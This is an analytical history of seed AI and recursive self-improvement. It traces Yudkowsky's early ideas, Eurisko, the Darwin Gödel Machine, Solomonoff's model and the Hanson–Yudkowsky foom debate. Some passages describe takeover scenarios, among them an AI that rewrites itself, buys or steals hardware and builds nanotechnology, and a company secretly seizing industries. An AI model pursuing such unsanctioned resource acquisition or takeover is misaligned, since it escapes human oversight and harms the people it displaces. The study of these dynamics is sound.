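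Yudkowsky expected the codic cortex to be especially powerful when combined with human-like thought. The AI would watch large pieces of code as they ran, which would make its rare mistakes very easy to find. More processing power would also let it perceive finer detail. He argued in 1998 that knowing a trillion words does people little good if the AI has heard only a hundred but has worked out the concept of a letter. He based his claim that extra capacity has this effect on a mind on something he had "personally witnessed", and admitted that it was difficult to prove.

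### Tuning a program and inventing a new one

A small program can illustrate Yudkowsky's distinction between an AI that can only "optimize optimizers" and one that can write new abilities. Suppose the program has to find out whether any name appears twice in a list of 1,000. It compares each name with the 999 others, for a total of 999,000 comparisons.

An optimiser could skip comparing Jones with Smith after comparing Smith with Jones, which halves the number of comparisons to 499,500. It could also find a faster way to compare two names. A better programmer would do the same job by a different method, sorting the list first so that identical names end up next to each other. Sorting 1,000 names takes roughly 10,000 comparisons, and comparing each name with the next takes 999 more.

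Suppose the program should also recognise that "Jon Smith" and "John Smith" are probably the same person. Making it faster will not give it this ability. Someone must realise that names can be misspelt, find a way to measure how similar two spellings are, and decide how similar they must be to count as a match.

Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI that could create a wholly new design with a new purpose. But he expected even the third version of his planned software to produce only a "superbly optimized design", perhaps with some new tricks. Sorting the names would count as a new trick, but it also gives a reason to doubt that the boundary between new tricks and new designs is as sharp as he made it. A search for better methods will sometimes find one that makes a new purpose possible. Once the names are sorted, for example, it is easy to look one up by its first few letters.

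He thought an AI that fully understood itself would be only a short step from inventing. He argued that if a search through every possible design would find an innovation in theory, a self-modifying mind that understands search trees should be able to innovate in practice. This doesn't follow, because a mind can understand how to search the possibilities and still have no idea where to look. With an alphabet of 50 characters, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ possible texts just 100 characters long, far too many to check one by one.

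### Programs that could already inspect themselves

Programs had been able to examine and process their own code for decades before Yudkowsky wrote. In 1962 Tim Hart and Mike Levin at MIT wrote a Lisp compiler in Lisp, then ran it in an interpreter to compile its own source code. This is now a routine way to produce a compiler.

The gains soon stop, as they do in Yampolskiy's example of a compiler that rewrites itself. Suppose someone writes the source code of a compiler with excellent rules for making programs fast, and an old, poor compiler turns it into a working program, A. This program applies the rules but runs slowly. When A compiles the same source code, it produces B, which applies the same rules and runs fast. When B compiles the source code, the result is normally identical to B, because A and B follow the same rules.

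Yudkowsky planned something more ambitious, an AI that at the "self-optimizing compiler" stage would translate any language into Flare and Flare into fast machine code. It would understand what a program was doing and could rewrite it accordingly. It could also read all of its own program, since it could look at the machine code in memory. Yudkowsky credited the self-optimizing compiler to Dan Clemmensen, another Singularity enthusiast.

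In 1982 Brian Cantwell Smith, also at MIT, described a language called 3-Lisp in which a program could inspect itself while running. An interpreter for an ordinary language keeps records of what each name currently stands for and what remains to be done, but the program it is running can't access them. In 3-Lisp, a program can call a "reflective" procedure that receives these records as ordinary data, along with the expression the interpreter is working on. The procedure can examine the records, change them, and let the program continue from the altered state. A program could use this, for instance, to find out why it was stuck or to abandon a calculation halfway.

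Smith insisted that a program's description of itself must be causally connected to the program, so that changing the description changes what the program does. He also treated the interpreter as a 3-Lisp program with its own interpreter, and so on without end, which let a program reflect on its own reflections. A computer only has to create the levels that the program uses.

Smith's language therefore provided very complete access to a running program almost twenty years before *The Plan*. Yudkowsky wanted similar access in Flare, where the program, its data and its current state would all use one readable format. But he compared Flare with ordinary Lisp and Perl, and little evidence suggests that he got the idea from Smith.

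3-Lisp had no goals and no way to tell a better program from a worse one, so a human programmer had to write each reflective procedure and decide what it should do. Eurisko, in some ways its opposite, had goals and a crude measure of worth but only a partial description of itself. The part of Yudkowsky's definition about reading and rewriting source code therefore described something programs could already do. Nobody, including Yudkowsky, had a program that could do this and also represent what the code was for.

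### Starting below human level

A natural first step toward a machine that redesigns itself might be to build a very intelligent one. According to LessWrong's *Seed AI*, most approaches to general AI try to produce a mind with human-level ability straight away.

Yudkowsky's best reason for starting from a low level of ability was that the AI wouldn't need to be good at everything. He regarded code as its "ancestral savannah", the environment it was suited to. A program with only part of a human mind, but with a sense for code (the codic cortex) and a computer's speed and accuracy, might already equal a human programmer. It could then improve its weaker abilities by writing better code for them. Without the codic cortex the AI would be a poor programmer, so the case for a low starting point depends heavily on it.

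Yudkowsky also thought computing power could make up for some lack of intelligence. He suggested that if nanotechnology arrived before AI, people could have a "brute-force" seed AI ready to run on the enormously fast computers that would follow. He compared it to Deep Blue, which he believed had examined two billion chess moves a second to Kasparov's two, and concluded that Deep Blue had won with about a billionth of Kasparov's intelligence. The usual figure for Deep Blue is 200 million positions a second, but his point holds with that figure too.

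The bigger difficulty is that brute-force search works unusually well in chess, because the rules define every legal move and a computer can evaluate a position in a tiny fraction of a second. An AI that has changed how it thinks may need to work on varied problems for days to find out whether it has become more intelligent. A fleet of spaceships is far simpler to judge than a mind, yet Eurisko had to run a simulated battle of at least two minutes to compare two fleets.

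Starting low makes the first version easier to build but leaves the AI with less ability for the hardest step, going from competent programming to inventing new mental abilities. Yudkowsky knew this. He doubted that an AI able to optimise its whole program would have the "fundamental spark of creativity" it needed to go further, and expected that people would have to add it.

### Why Eurisko stalled

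In 1998, Yudkowsky wrote that Eurisko's "great acknowledged lack was the ability to program new domains". He took this as a precedent for his own prediction that an AI would get stuck until it understood architecture.

He was right that Eurisko depended on Lenat whenever it moved to a new field. But this doesn't explain why Eurisko did so poorly in mathematics, where it already had a domain, so something else must also have been wrong.

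Yudkowsky's diagnosis is nevertheless close to one of Lenat's. By 1983 Lenat was stressing representation, which is also the first job of a domdule. Both men thought that a program needs a form of description suited to its subject, and that a person had been supplying it. But Lenat set out to write down common knowledge by hand, while Yudkowsky wanted a program that could create its own domdules.

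In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the future of AI with Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts, later published as a book. He still thought Eurisko might be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. He now argued that it had stalled because its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements. He attributed this to a lack of "insight", by which he meant the abstract knowledge that lets people move quickly through a huge number of possibilities. He also said that Lenat had gone on to waste his life on Cyc.

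Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was ignoring the theory of Lenat, who had built Eurisko. Lenat had concluded from the program that architecture was overrated and that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little. Hanson found this quite plausible, and thought that anyone who admired Eurisko so much should take Lenat's conclusion seriously. Yudkowsky replied only with the titles of five of his earlier essays. Hanson read them as arguing, among other things, that AI researchers had wasted their time on messy systems of logic, but he didn't think this counted against Lenat.

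Hanson had a point about the reply, but an inventor can be wrong about why an invention failed. By 2008 Lenat had been working on Cyc for twenty-four years, and it still could not take over its own education. Lenat could always answer that it needed more knowledge, which makes his theory hard to refute. Yudkowsky's explanation has a similar weakness. He was right that Eurisko's improvements did not produce enough further improvements, but this does little more than describe the stall. Only his claim about insight explains anything, and he had no experiment to support it.

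The two sides also disagreed less than it seemed, because insight is a kind of knowledge. They differed over which kind matters. A programmer who knows that sorting brings identical items together can use that principle in thousands of programs, whereas Cyc mostly contained ordinary facts, such as that people stay dead after they die. If an AI mainly needs a few powerful principles, one good design might be enough for rapid self-improvement, but if it needs millions of facts, progress will be slower and depend on many people's work. The second possibility fit Hanson's wider view that cycles of mutual improvement usually run out quickly.

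### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A more recent program rewrites its own source code with the help of a language model that has plenty of both kinds of knowledge. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent, a program that gives a language model a task and tools to carry it out. Their first version was deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing whole files. It was written in Python and could edit its own code like any other.

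The system repeats the following cycle:

1. It chooses an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It receives the proposal as a programming task and writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding problems, beginning with ten easy checks of whether it can still edit code, and discards it if it can't.
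5. All the other new agents join the archive, including those that score worse than their parents.

Unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't have to prove that a change will help before making it. It also keeps agents that score poorly, so it can return to an idea that looked bad at first. On the way to the best agent, the score twice fell below a parent's before later changes raised it to a new high.

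Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds of this over about two weeks. The share of problems solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, which uses real problems from open-source software projects. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 38 per cent on a sample of 50 tasks. On the full set of exercises, the same agent scored only 30.7 per cent, against 14.2 for the original. One would expect such a drop after picking the best of many agents on a small test, because the top scorer is usually lucky as well as good. The SWE-bench result comes from at most 200 tasks and is probably a little too high as well, but luck can't explain a gain of 30 points.

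The agent learned to view selected lines of a file instead of the whole thing, and to replace a particular piece of text without rewriting everything around it. It also began to make several attempts at a problem and ask a language model to choose the best. These changes also helped when the agent ran on other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench problems and the improved agent solved 59.5 per cent.

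In the experiment most relevant to seed AI, the original agent wrote all the modifications. The agents it produced got better, but its own ability to produce them stayed the same. Progress was good at first but soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving. This is good evidence that the rewritten agents were better at rewriting, although 80 rounds are too few to show how long that would continue.

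The agent could not alter the language model, the archive or the rule for choosing parents, and people had chosen the tests. Zhang and colleagues also had to assume that an agent that is better at coding problems is better at improving itself. Later researchers have worked on some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified.

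These experiments show that a program with both general facts and programming skill can usefully rewrite its own source code, which Eurisko hardly ever managed. They can't settle the argument about which of the two Eurisko needed more, because a language model brings both.

Yudkowsky assumed in his definition that an AI's intelligence would be in its source code, where the AI could read it, understand the reason for each part and think of something better. The Darwin Gödel Machine's source code is a fairly small program that directs a language model. Most of the system's ability is in the model's billions of numbers, which were set by training rather than written by a person. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version might rewrite the script that trains the model. It could then change how those numbers are set, but it would still have no source code from which it could understand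 them.

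## When each improvement helps the next

An AI that can usefully rewrite its own code might still run out of improvements after finding a few. Max More raised a doubt of this kind in the 1998 colloquium. He had noticed that people who heard Vinge's argument rarely objected to the jump from human-level to superhuman AI. Far more of them doubted that anyone would reach human level at all. More himself had "no doubt" about human-level AI but doubted that an immediate leap beyond it would follow.

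Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised, because it was a question about AI and cognitive science and therefore had an answer. That answer grew into *Coding a Transhuman AI*.

Yudkowsky's quick answer depended on what "human-level" means. He argued that a computer with every human mental ability would already be well beyond a human, because of its speed and its sense for code. If More meant this, he had already granted most of what he wanted to deny. But Yudkowsky saw that "human-level" could also describe an AI that has only part of a human mind but reaches human ability overall through its advantages as a computer. Such an AI would have little ability beyond a human's and might stay at that level. To address this case, he needed to explain how an AI's intelligence changes over time.

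### Intelligence, efficiency and power

In Yudkowsky's account, an AI's *power* and *efficiency* together determine its *intelligence*. Power is the computing resources the AI has, and efficiency is how much intelligence its program gets out of a given amount of power. Intelligence in turn raises efficiency, because a more intelligent AI is better at optimising its own code.

Power hardly changes in the short term. Even an AI that used the entire Internet would reach a maximum and have to wait months for ordinary hardware progress to raise it. Power would rise sharply only once the AI was intelligent enough to advance technology itself, for instance by improving circuit designs or helping with nanotechnology. Until then, nearly all the AI's growth has to come from efficiency.

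The AI hits a *bottleneck* when further intelligence brings almost no further efficiency. Yudkowsky thought it might sometimes get past one by running ten times more slowly to make its searches ten times as large. This might not be enough if the cause lay deep in its architecture. At the Transcend Point, each gain in intelligence raises efficiency enough to produce an equal or greater gain, "or at any rate an increment that sustains the reaction". Later the AI would reach a "Singularity Point", where its gains raise its power as well as its efficiency.

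Yudkowsky considered how much computing power the first seed AI would need. If its programmers did a clumsy job, a crude version might take a hundred times the power of a human brain. That AI would be slow and very expensive, but if it ever became as efficient as the brain, it could run its old mind on 1 per cent of its hardware and use the rest to grow. If the programmers instead did better than evolution, and the AI reached human ability on a tenth of the brain's power, it might have no spare hardware and no way to make itself more efficient. Yudkowsky thought it could then stay at human level through two or three doublings of computer power, for ten years at most.

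So a badly written AI could improve more abruptly than a well-written one. This is a good point, and it doesn't depend on his theory of architecture, because any project that needs a huge computer to get a program working at all will still have that computer when a person or an AI makes the program efficient.

Yudkowsky's overall forecast, which he also posted to the mailing list, was "a bottleneck followed by a sharp snap upwards". He expected the AI's intelligence to start rising sharply from below human level, pass it rapidly, and stop rising only when the AI was intelligent enough to create the nanotechnology he called rapid infrastructure.

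Yudkowsky was less sure of this than the phrase suggests. He saw that More's doubt could be put more strongly. All humans have roughly the same intelligence, which may be a coincidence but may also show where minds in general get stuck. Yudkowsky admitted that he was "hoist on my own petard", because under his own Algernon's Law, evolution would already have made any easy improvement to the human brain that was worth having. He replied that people do not wire their own brains, so the human level shows only where evolution's wiring process got stuck. He added that brains stopped growing because the benefit of extra neurons did not justify the energy they used.

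That reply removes the evidence for a bottleneck at human level, but it gives no reason to think there isn't one just above it. He didn't know whether he could Transcend if he could reprogram his own neurons, and thought he would probably cripple himself by accident first. During the argument he said twice that More could be right and once that More could be wrong.

### The loop as a single number

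Yudkowsky described his threshold in words, but it is easier to examine as a ratio. The following is a restatement of his idea, with a symbol he did not use in 1998. Let r be the size of each gain divided by the size of the gain before it. If the first gain is 1, all the gains together come to

1 + r + r² + r³ + …

When r is less than 1, this sum has a limit, 1/(1 − r). With r at 0.5, the total gain stays below 2 however long the process runs, and with r at 0.9 it stays below 10. With r at 1.1, each gain is larger than the last and the total grows without limit.

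| r | Total of first 3 gains | First 10 | First 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 9.9 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 10 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 1,164 |

A small difference in r near 1 has very little effect at first but an enormous effect eventually. After only three rounds, an observer would have to distinguish a total of 2.7 from a total of 3.3, which would be hard with any realistic test of intelligence.

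In Yudkowsky's scheme, r depends on how much efficiency each unit of intelligence adds and how much intelligence each unit of efficiency adds while power stays the same. If a unit of intelligence adds 2 units of efficiency, and each of those adds 0.4 units of intelligence, r is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. An AI can therefore stall even if it is an excellent programmer, because faster code makes it only slightly more intelligent. A self-optimising compiler is the extreme case, with an r close to zero.

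Nobody had measured either quantity in 1998. Yudkowsky had no unit of intelligence, so it is unclear what an "equal" gain would be, or whether the step from a beginner to a competent programmer is the same size as the step from a competent programmer to a brilliant one. The table also keeps r constant, while a real AI's r would change as it used up the easy improvements or learned better ways to find new ones. His forecast requires r to rise above 1 before the AI reaches human level and stay above 1 until the AI is far past it. He gave some reasons to expect this, such as the advantage of a sense for code, but they are only reasons to expect large gains early on.

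The ratio also doesn't measure how long each round takes. With an r of 1.1, each round could take half as long as the previous one, and then all the rounds, however many there are, would fit into twice the time of the first. But each round could also take twice as long as the previous one, in which case fifty rounds would take about three trillion years if the first took a day.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

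Thirteen years before Yudkowsky's analysis, Ray Solomonoff, known for his mathematical theory of prediction from data, published a model that did include time. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that people had built machines about as capable as human scientists and asked what would happen when the machines joined the effort to make computing cheaper.

He used c for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, x for the computing power a dollar buys, and R for the rate of spending on machines. Both c and x start at 1. His equations are

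dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c.

In the first equation, the community grows faster when people spend more or when machines are cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the community's size. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733 so that a community of constant size 1 would halve the cost of computing every four years, roughly the trend he saw in 1985. A community twice as large would halve it in two years.

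The two equations combine into

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R,

and the squared term makes c reach infinity at a definite date. If the yearly budget is enough, at starting prices, to buy machines equal to the whole human community (R = 1), this takes about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. Spending less makes surprisingly little difference, because machines keep getting cheaper while the buyers wait.

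Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. He estimated a whole community at ten thousand such machines, which would have cost 100 billion dollars then and about 100 million in 2025. Spending ten million dollars a year from 2025 gives R = 0.1, which puts the infinity in about 2036.

He did not believe in the infinity, writing that infinities in science usually mean the equations stop being valid as they approach them. The assumption he trusted least was that computing would keep getting cheaper, because earlier drops in cost had required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. For technologies not yet discovered, he said, people have only "a faith based on performance of the past". He still thought the artificial community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He compared the result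 to presenting people with relativity, aeroplanes, fission power, lasers, computers and the rest of a century's inventions in a single year.

The second equation has a more serious problem. It implies that doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. The eighteenfold increase in chip researchers that Bloom and his colleagues reported should have made progress eighteen times faster, but it only kept the pace steady.

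The runaway could still happen if this problem were milder. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that help one another, in an economy that reinvests some of its growing output in research. Growth in the model becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. Solomonoff included only part of this feedback, because he kept spending constant. In an afterthought, he suggested another effect that would favour a runaway. The parts of one large machine can communicate far better than separate scientists can, so a machine with n times the capacity might do much more than n times the research.

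His model differs from seed AI because no machine in it rewrites its own program. The equations describe a growing population of machines running on ever cheaper hardware. He did list a machine that "could usefully work on the problem of self-improvement" among his milestones, and noted that Lenat had not got Eurisko to devise good heuristics for itself, but the equations don't include this milestone.

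Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing at the institute Yudkowsky had founded, listed Solomonoff's paper among earlier discussions, but that is too late to show that Yudkowsky knew it in 1998. He wrote then that a self-improving reaction might go on forever, reach infinity in a finite time or die out, "depending on who you ask", so he had encountered someone's claim that it could reach infinity. That claim may have been Solomonoff's, but anyone who assumes that each doubling takes half as long as the last will get the same result.

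### Drexler's engineers and Vinge's clock

Drexler described a similar process without equations in *Engines of Creation*. He distinguished "technical AI", which does engineering, from "social AI", which deals with people, and argued that an automated engineer needs only the technical kind. Automated engineers would help design better computers and better automated engineers. If molecular machinery built what they designed, they would run on hardware far faster than a human brain.

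Yudkowsky knew Drexler's work well, and it is the obvious source for his idea that an AI's power rises sharply once it has nanotechnology. Drexler's loop, though, requires somebody or something to physically build each new computer, whereas Yudkowsky expected his AI to make most of its progress on the computer it already had.

Vinge's 1993 claim was mainly about speed. He wrote that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, it could create still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He argued that natural selection has to test everything on live animals, whereas people can ask "what if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such simulations much faster than people do would, in his view, be a similar leap.

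This is a reason to expect each round to be shorter, at least when thinking is the slow part, but it doesn't show that the gains will stay large. Vinge thought speed was a poor substitute for a better mind. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would arrive at any human insight, even after living the equivalent of a thousand years.

Vinge also described how the process might fail. Hardware could stop improving in the early 2000s because people were unable to automate the design work needed to improve it further. People would have some very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". In Yudkowsky's terms, this is a bottleneck in power, and Vinge published the idea five years before *Singularity Analysis*.

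### Three loops at different speeds

Solomonoff, Drexler and Vinge all based their arguments on faster or cheaper hardware. In Good's 1965 argument, each machine designs a better successor. A program could also improve its own code while the hardware stays the same, as Minsky predicted in 1966.

These loops run at very different speeds. Designing a new chip and building a factory for it take years. A new machine can arrive as soon as its designers finish it, but they may need to build or train it from scratch. A program can test a change to its own code in minutes if a quick test can show that the change helps.

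Yudkowsky drew a related distinction on 12 September 1998, in a reply to another list member, Hal Finney. Finney had pointed out that in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* the Singularity comes from technology that joins people into a group mind, with no advanced AI. Yudkowsky agreed, but called this route a "two-stage cycle", in which intelligent people develop a technology that makes people more intelligent, and they then develop a better one. He thought brain-enhancing surgery would need years of preparation and would have to begin in infancy to be really effective. He expected pure AI to get there sooner because it has a "one-step" cycle, in which intelligence improves intelligence directly.

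By this count the hardware loop also has two stages, because the intelligence has to improve a chip before the chip can improve the intelligence. Yudkowsky's preference for self-rewriting code was therefore a claim about which loop is fastest. He had a good case for that, but there are reasons to doubt that the loop also has the highest r. Code on a fixed computer can get only so efficient, whereas hardware has improved a thousandfold many times over.

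People still group these loops together. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" for anything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing most of it. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two economists complained that very different definitions of the term had caused a lot of confusion.

### Hanson's imaginary tool company

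*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the two men's 2008 exchange. "Foom" is slang for a very sudden rise in an AI's ability. Hanson opened by asking readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to improve them in secret until it can suddenly take over most of the world's industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

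Hanson agreed that such cycles are real and contribute to growth. Tool A helps to improve B, B helps to improve C, and C helps to improve A. When the cycle is short and each tool helps the next a lot, the tools can improve very quickly. But he thought these bursts of improvement usually run out, and that only three in human history had been large and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

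Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help their makers build better tools. Engelbart's team developed the mouse and a working hypertext system, and in 1968 demonstrated both, along with video conferencing, to a thousand computer professionals. Hanson thought no one had come closer to running a real UberTool. Yet the team was not radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

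Hanson thought most tools need a few key insights and then "thousands of small insights", which accumulate among a large community of people who build and use the tools. He didn't think Engelbart had missed some important idea, and doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped him much. He asked why a small team of AIs, or a single one, should be an exception. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he makes the same point about minds. He thinks intelligence consists of many tools that are each only partly general, and that most of the value is in the specific ones.

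Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He proposed a factor called "recursivity", which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes part of its own resources or structure. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson said he wasn't sure he understood the idea and didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

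To understand Yudkowsky's reply, suppose editing documents takes 10 per cent of a team's time. A tool that doubles the speed of editing saves the team 5 per cent, and the next such tool saves 2.5. Neither tool changes the researchers' brains, which do most of the work. An AI that improved its own thinking, however, would speed up everything it did by thinking.

That is a real difference, but it only partly answers Hanson, because an AI would also depend on things outside itself, such as chips, experiments and the experience of users. The Darwin Gödel Machine offers some evidence for both sides. Its agents found several small insights about their own tools without a community of users, but they did so using a language model that had learned from a great deal of other people's work.

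### Yudkowsky's attempts to define recursion

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a December 2008 post, Yudkowsky explained what he meant with a story about money. A friend who spends everything he earns agrees to invest, and buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. He believes he is now taking advantage of recursion, but he plans to spend the $500 every year, so the payments never earn anything themselves. After fifty years he has his $10,000 back and has spent $25,000. If he had reinvested every payment at the same 5 per cent, he would have about $115,000.

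In the comments under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky put the idea into symbols. Suppose that y, some measure of progress, has been growing with time as

y = F(t).

Adding recursion, he wrote, describes cases where one might naively rewrite this as

dy/dt = F(y),

so that the rate of progress depends on the progress already made. If F(t) is simply t, steady growth becomes exponential growth. If F(t) is already exponential, y reaches infinity in a finite time, as in Solomonoff's model. Yudkowsky also said that most AIs would not take off like this, because the process can stall for a very long time when F is flat or bounded. This was his explanation for why self-optimising compilers don't explode.

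A commenter in the same thread pointed out that it is an open question which AIs would obey the new equation. The commenter also said that an equation either has this form or doesn't, so it was hard to see how Engelbart could be "not recursive *enough*". These are fair objections. The second equation depends on how quickly a mind of ability y would work, but the curve F records only what researchers of fairly constant ability achieved over a number of years.

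Yudkowsky made a bolder claim in another post that month, *Recursive Self-Improvement*. According to a LessWrong summary, a process that is good at improving other processes should either flatline or go "FOOM" when it is applied to itself, and is extremely unlikely to progress at anything like a human pace. The table of gains shows why this idea is attractive, since growth is either trivial or enormous unless r is very close to 1.

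But a loop that is ready to take off can still depend on something slow. Once an AI has used up the improvements available on its present hardware, it has to wait for new chips and can progress only as fast as the chip industry. Yudkowsky's earlier, more tentative account was better on this point. In 1998 he described a similar situation, in which a seed AI might stay at human level for up to ten years while computers caught up.

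### The open problem of 2013

Fifteen years after predicting a sharp snap upwards, Yudkowsky conceded in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that researchers had made very little attempt to model Good's idea, in which intelligent machines make more intelligent ones. They had written formal models of economic speedups, but even Hanson's equations for an economy run by copies of human minds, which produced doubling times of months, included no mind smarter than a human. Yudkowsky quoted a 2010 survey by Anders Sandberg that found "a notable lack of models" of an intelligence explosion.

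He used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942, to introduce the problem. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. The team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps, and the reaction rate rose and levelled off after each step until k reached 1.0006. The rate then doubled every two minutes, and the team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes.

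The reaction doubled slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come out after a delay. With only the prompt neutrons, k was 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the delayed ones arrived. If k had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing from the analogy, but it shows why a return ratio is of little use without the length of the cycle. An AI that can rewrite its code today but must wait years for chips gets prompt returns from the code and delayed returns from the chips.

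He then described three positions:

- With k below 1 there is an "intelligence fizzle". Exponentially more work brings only steady gains, so reinvesting them achieves almost nothing. If a million units of work yield log₁₀(1,000,000) = 6 units of improvement, adding those 6 to the original million raises the yield by less than three millionths.
- With k slightly above 1 there is "combustion". No single AI matters much beside an economy of seven billion people, and growth speeds up gradually as machines take over more of the work. He attributed this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed that it was a fair account.
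- With prompt k well above 1 there is an explosion. One AI rewrites its software, buys or steals more hardware, and is soon intelligent enough to develop nanotechnology.

He favoured the explosion, partly because of human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so greater intelligence did not seem to become exponentially harder to produce. Humans also made all their later progress without being able to use any of it to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons.

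The evolutionary evidence is rather weak, as he partly recognised. *New report*, which announced the paper, lists as an open question how to allow for selection for intelligence probably getting stronger. If it was, the problem could have been getting harder even though equal steps took equal times. *New report* also describes the difficulty curves for evolution, human engineers and AI engineers as "almost certainly different". The point about reinvestment is stronger because it identifies something an AI could do that people could not, though it doesn't establish how much the AI would gain.

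Instead of calculating k, Yudkowsky proposed that people on each side write down the return curves they believed in, precisely enough for historical evidence to prove some of them wrong. This proposal was much more useful than another argument about Engelbart, and it gave Hanson's side a fair chance to win.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues made a rough estimate for present-day AI. They drew the feedback loops as diagrams and multiplied the elasticities along each one. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent, so their product plays much the same role as r. Their estimate suggests that the loops are not currently strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening. They also allow for AI systems that get better at AI research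 benchmarks without getting better at most other valuable work.

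## Who coined the terms and who has been credited

"Recursive self-improvement" had become an ordinary phrase by 2026, when economists were estimating the strength of AI's feedback loops. Different writers credit Good, Yudkowsky or Schmidhuber with it, partly because some mean the first person to have the idea, some the first to use the phrase, and others the person who made it widely known.

### The first uses of "seed AI"

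The earliest known use of "seed AI" is in Yudkowsky's (1998) announcement of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, posted on 7 September 1998. The term appears there in an alternative title and a section heading. About an hour later, he posted extracts from *Singularity Analysis* that include the phrase "self-enhancing trajectory of a seed AI". He may have used the term earlier in drafts or private messages.

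Yudkowsky told Rob Harris in November 1999 that he "was the person who invented the term" seed AI. Harris replied that it had "certainly got around a bit". People on a philosophy mailing list had been discussing "Seed AI" about eight months earlier, and Harris had taken it for a flashy name for what his AI lecturer called artificial life. Yudkowsky answered that he had published the term before that discussion, and that artificial-life researchers might have reinvented it with a completely different meaning.

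The dates support him, because the philosophy thread is from around March 1999, about six months after his announcement. The people on that list may have taken the term from him or thought of it themselves, since "seed" is an obvious metaphor for something small that grows. Either way, he used it first, unless an older text turns up.

In June 1999 Yudkowsky answered questions in a thread titled "Eliezer's Seed AI concept". So people on his own list already credited him with the concept as well as the term, but they had learned about seed AI from him and were unlikely to know who else had thought of it.

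### The first uses of "recursive self-improvement"

The origin of "recursive self-improvement" is less clear. In 1998 Yudkowsky wrote about "self-enhancement" and "self-enhancing intelligences". In May 2000 he announced version 2.0a of *Coding* as a guide to building a "self-improving or 'seed' AI" (Yudkowsky 2000), still without the word "recursive".

The earliest known dated use of the full phrase is in Yudkowsky's spring 2001 announcement, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. That June, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) included a section on seed AI and the Singularity. Forethought may mean this work when it cites "Yudkowsky 2001" for the term. Yudkowsky had not settled on the phrase, though, and in February 2002 he was still writing about a "recursively self-enhancing intelligence".

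Tom Cunningham, one of the economists who made the 2026 estimate, gives a later date for "recursive self-improvement". His *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects definitions from 28 publications and marks the one in which each term first appeared. For this term he chose the 2007 book chapter *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. But the definition he quotes from the chapter matches the one in the tax announcement word for word, and Yudkowsky had circulated the chapter as a draft in 2002.

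The 2001 announcement doesn't prove that Yudkowsky coined "recursive self-improvement". He said that he had invented "seed AI", but he is not known to have said the same about "recursive self-improvement". Much of the phrase was also old. Hall (2007) writes in *Self-improving AI* that self-improvement was among the topics proposed for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, and that the belief that an AI could go on learning and improving itself indefinitely had acquired a dismissive label, the "bootstrap fallacy". Programmers call a procedure recursive if it calls itself, so any of them could have added the adjective. The announcement shows only that someone had done so by spring 2001.

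### The term or the concept

In March 2026, Wikipedia's article *Recursive self-improvement* still said that Yudkowsky had coined the term "Seed AI". By October it said that he had coined the *concept*. The article cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for this, but the book supports only the older wording. It describes seed AI as a variation on Turing's child machine and says in a note that Yudkowsky introduced the "term".

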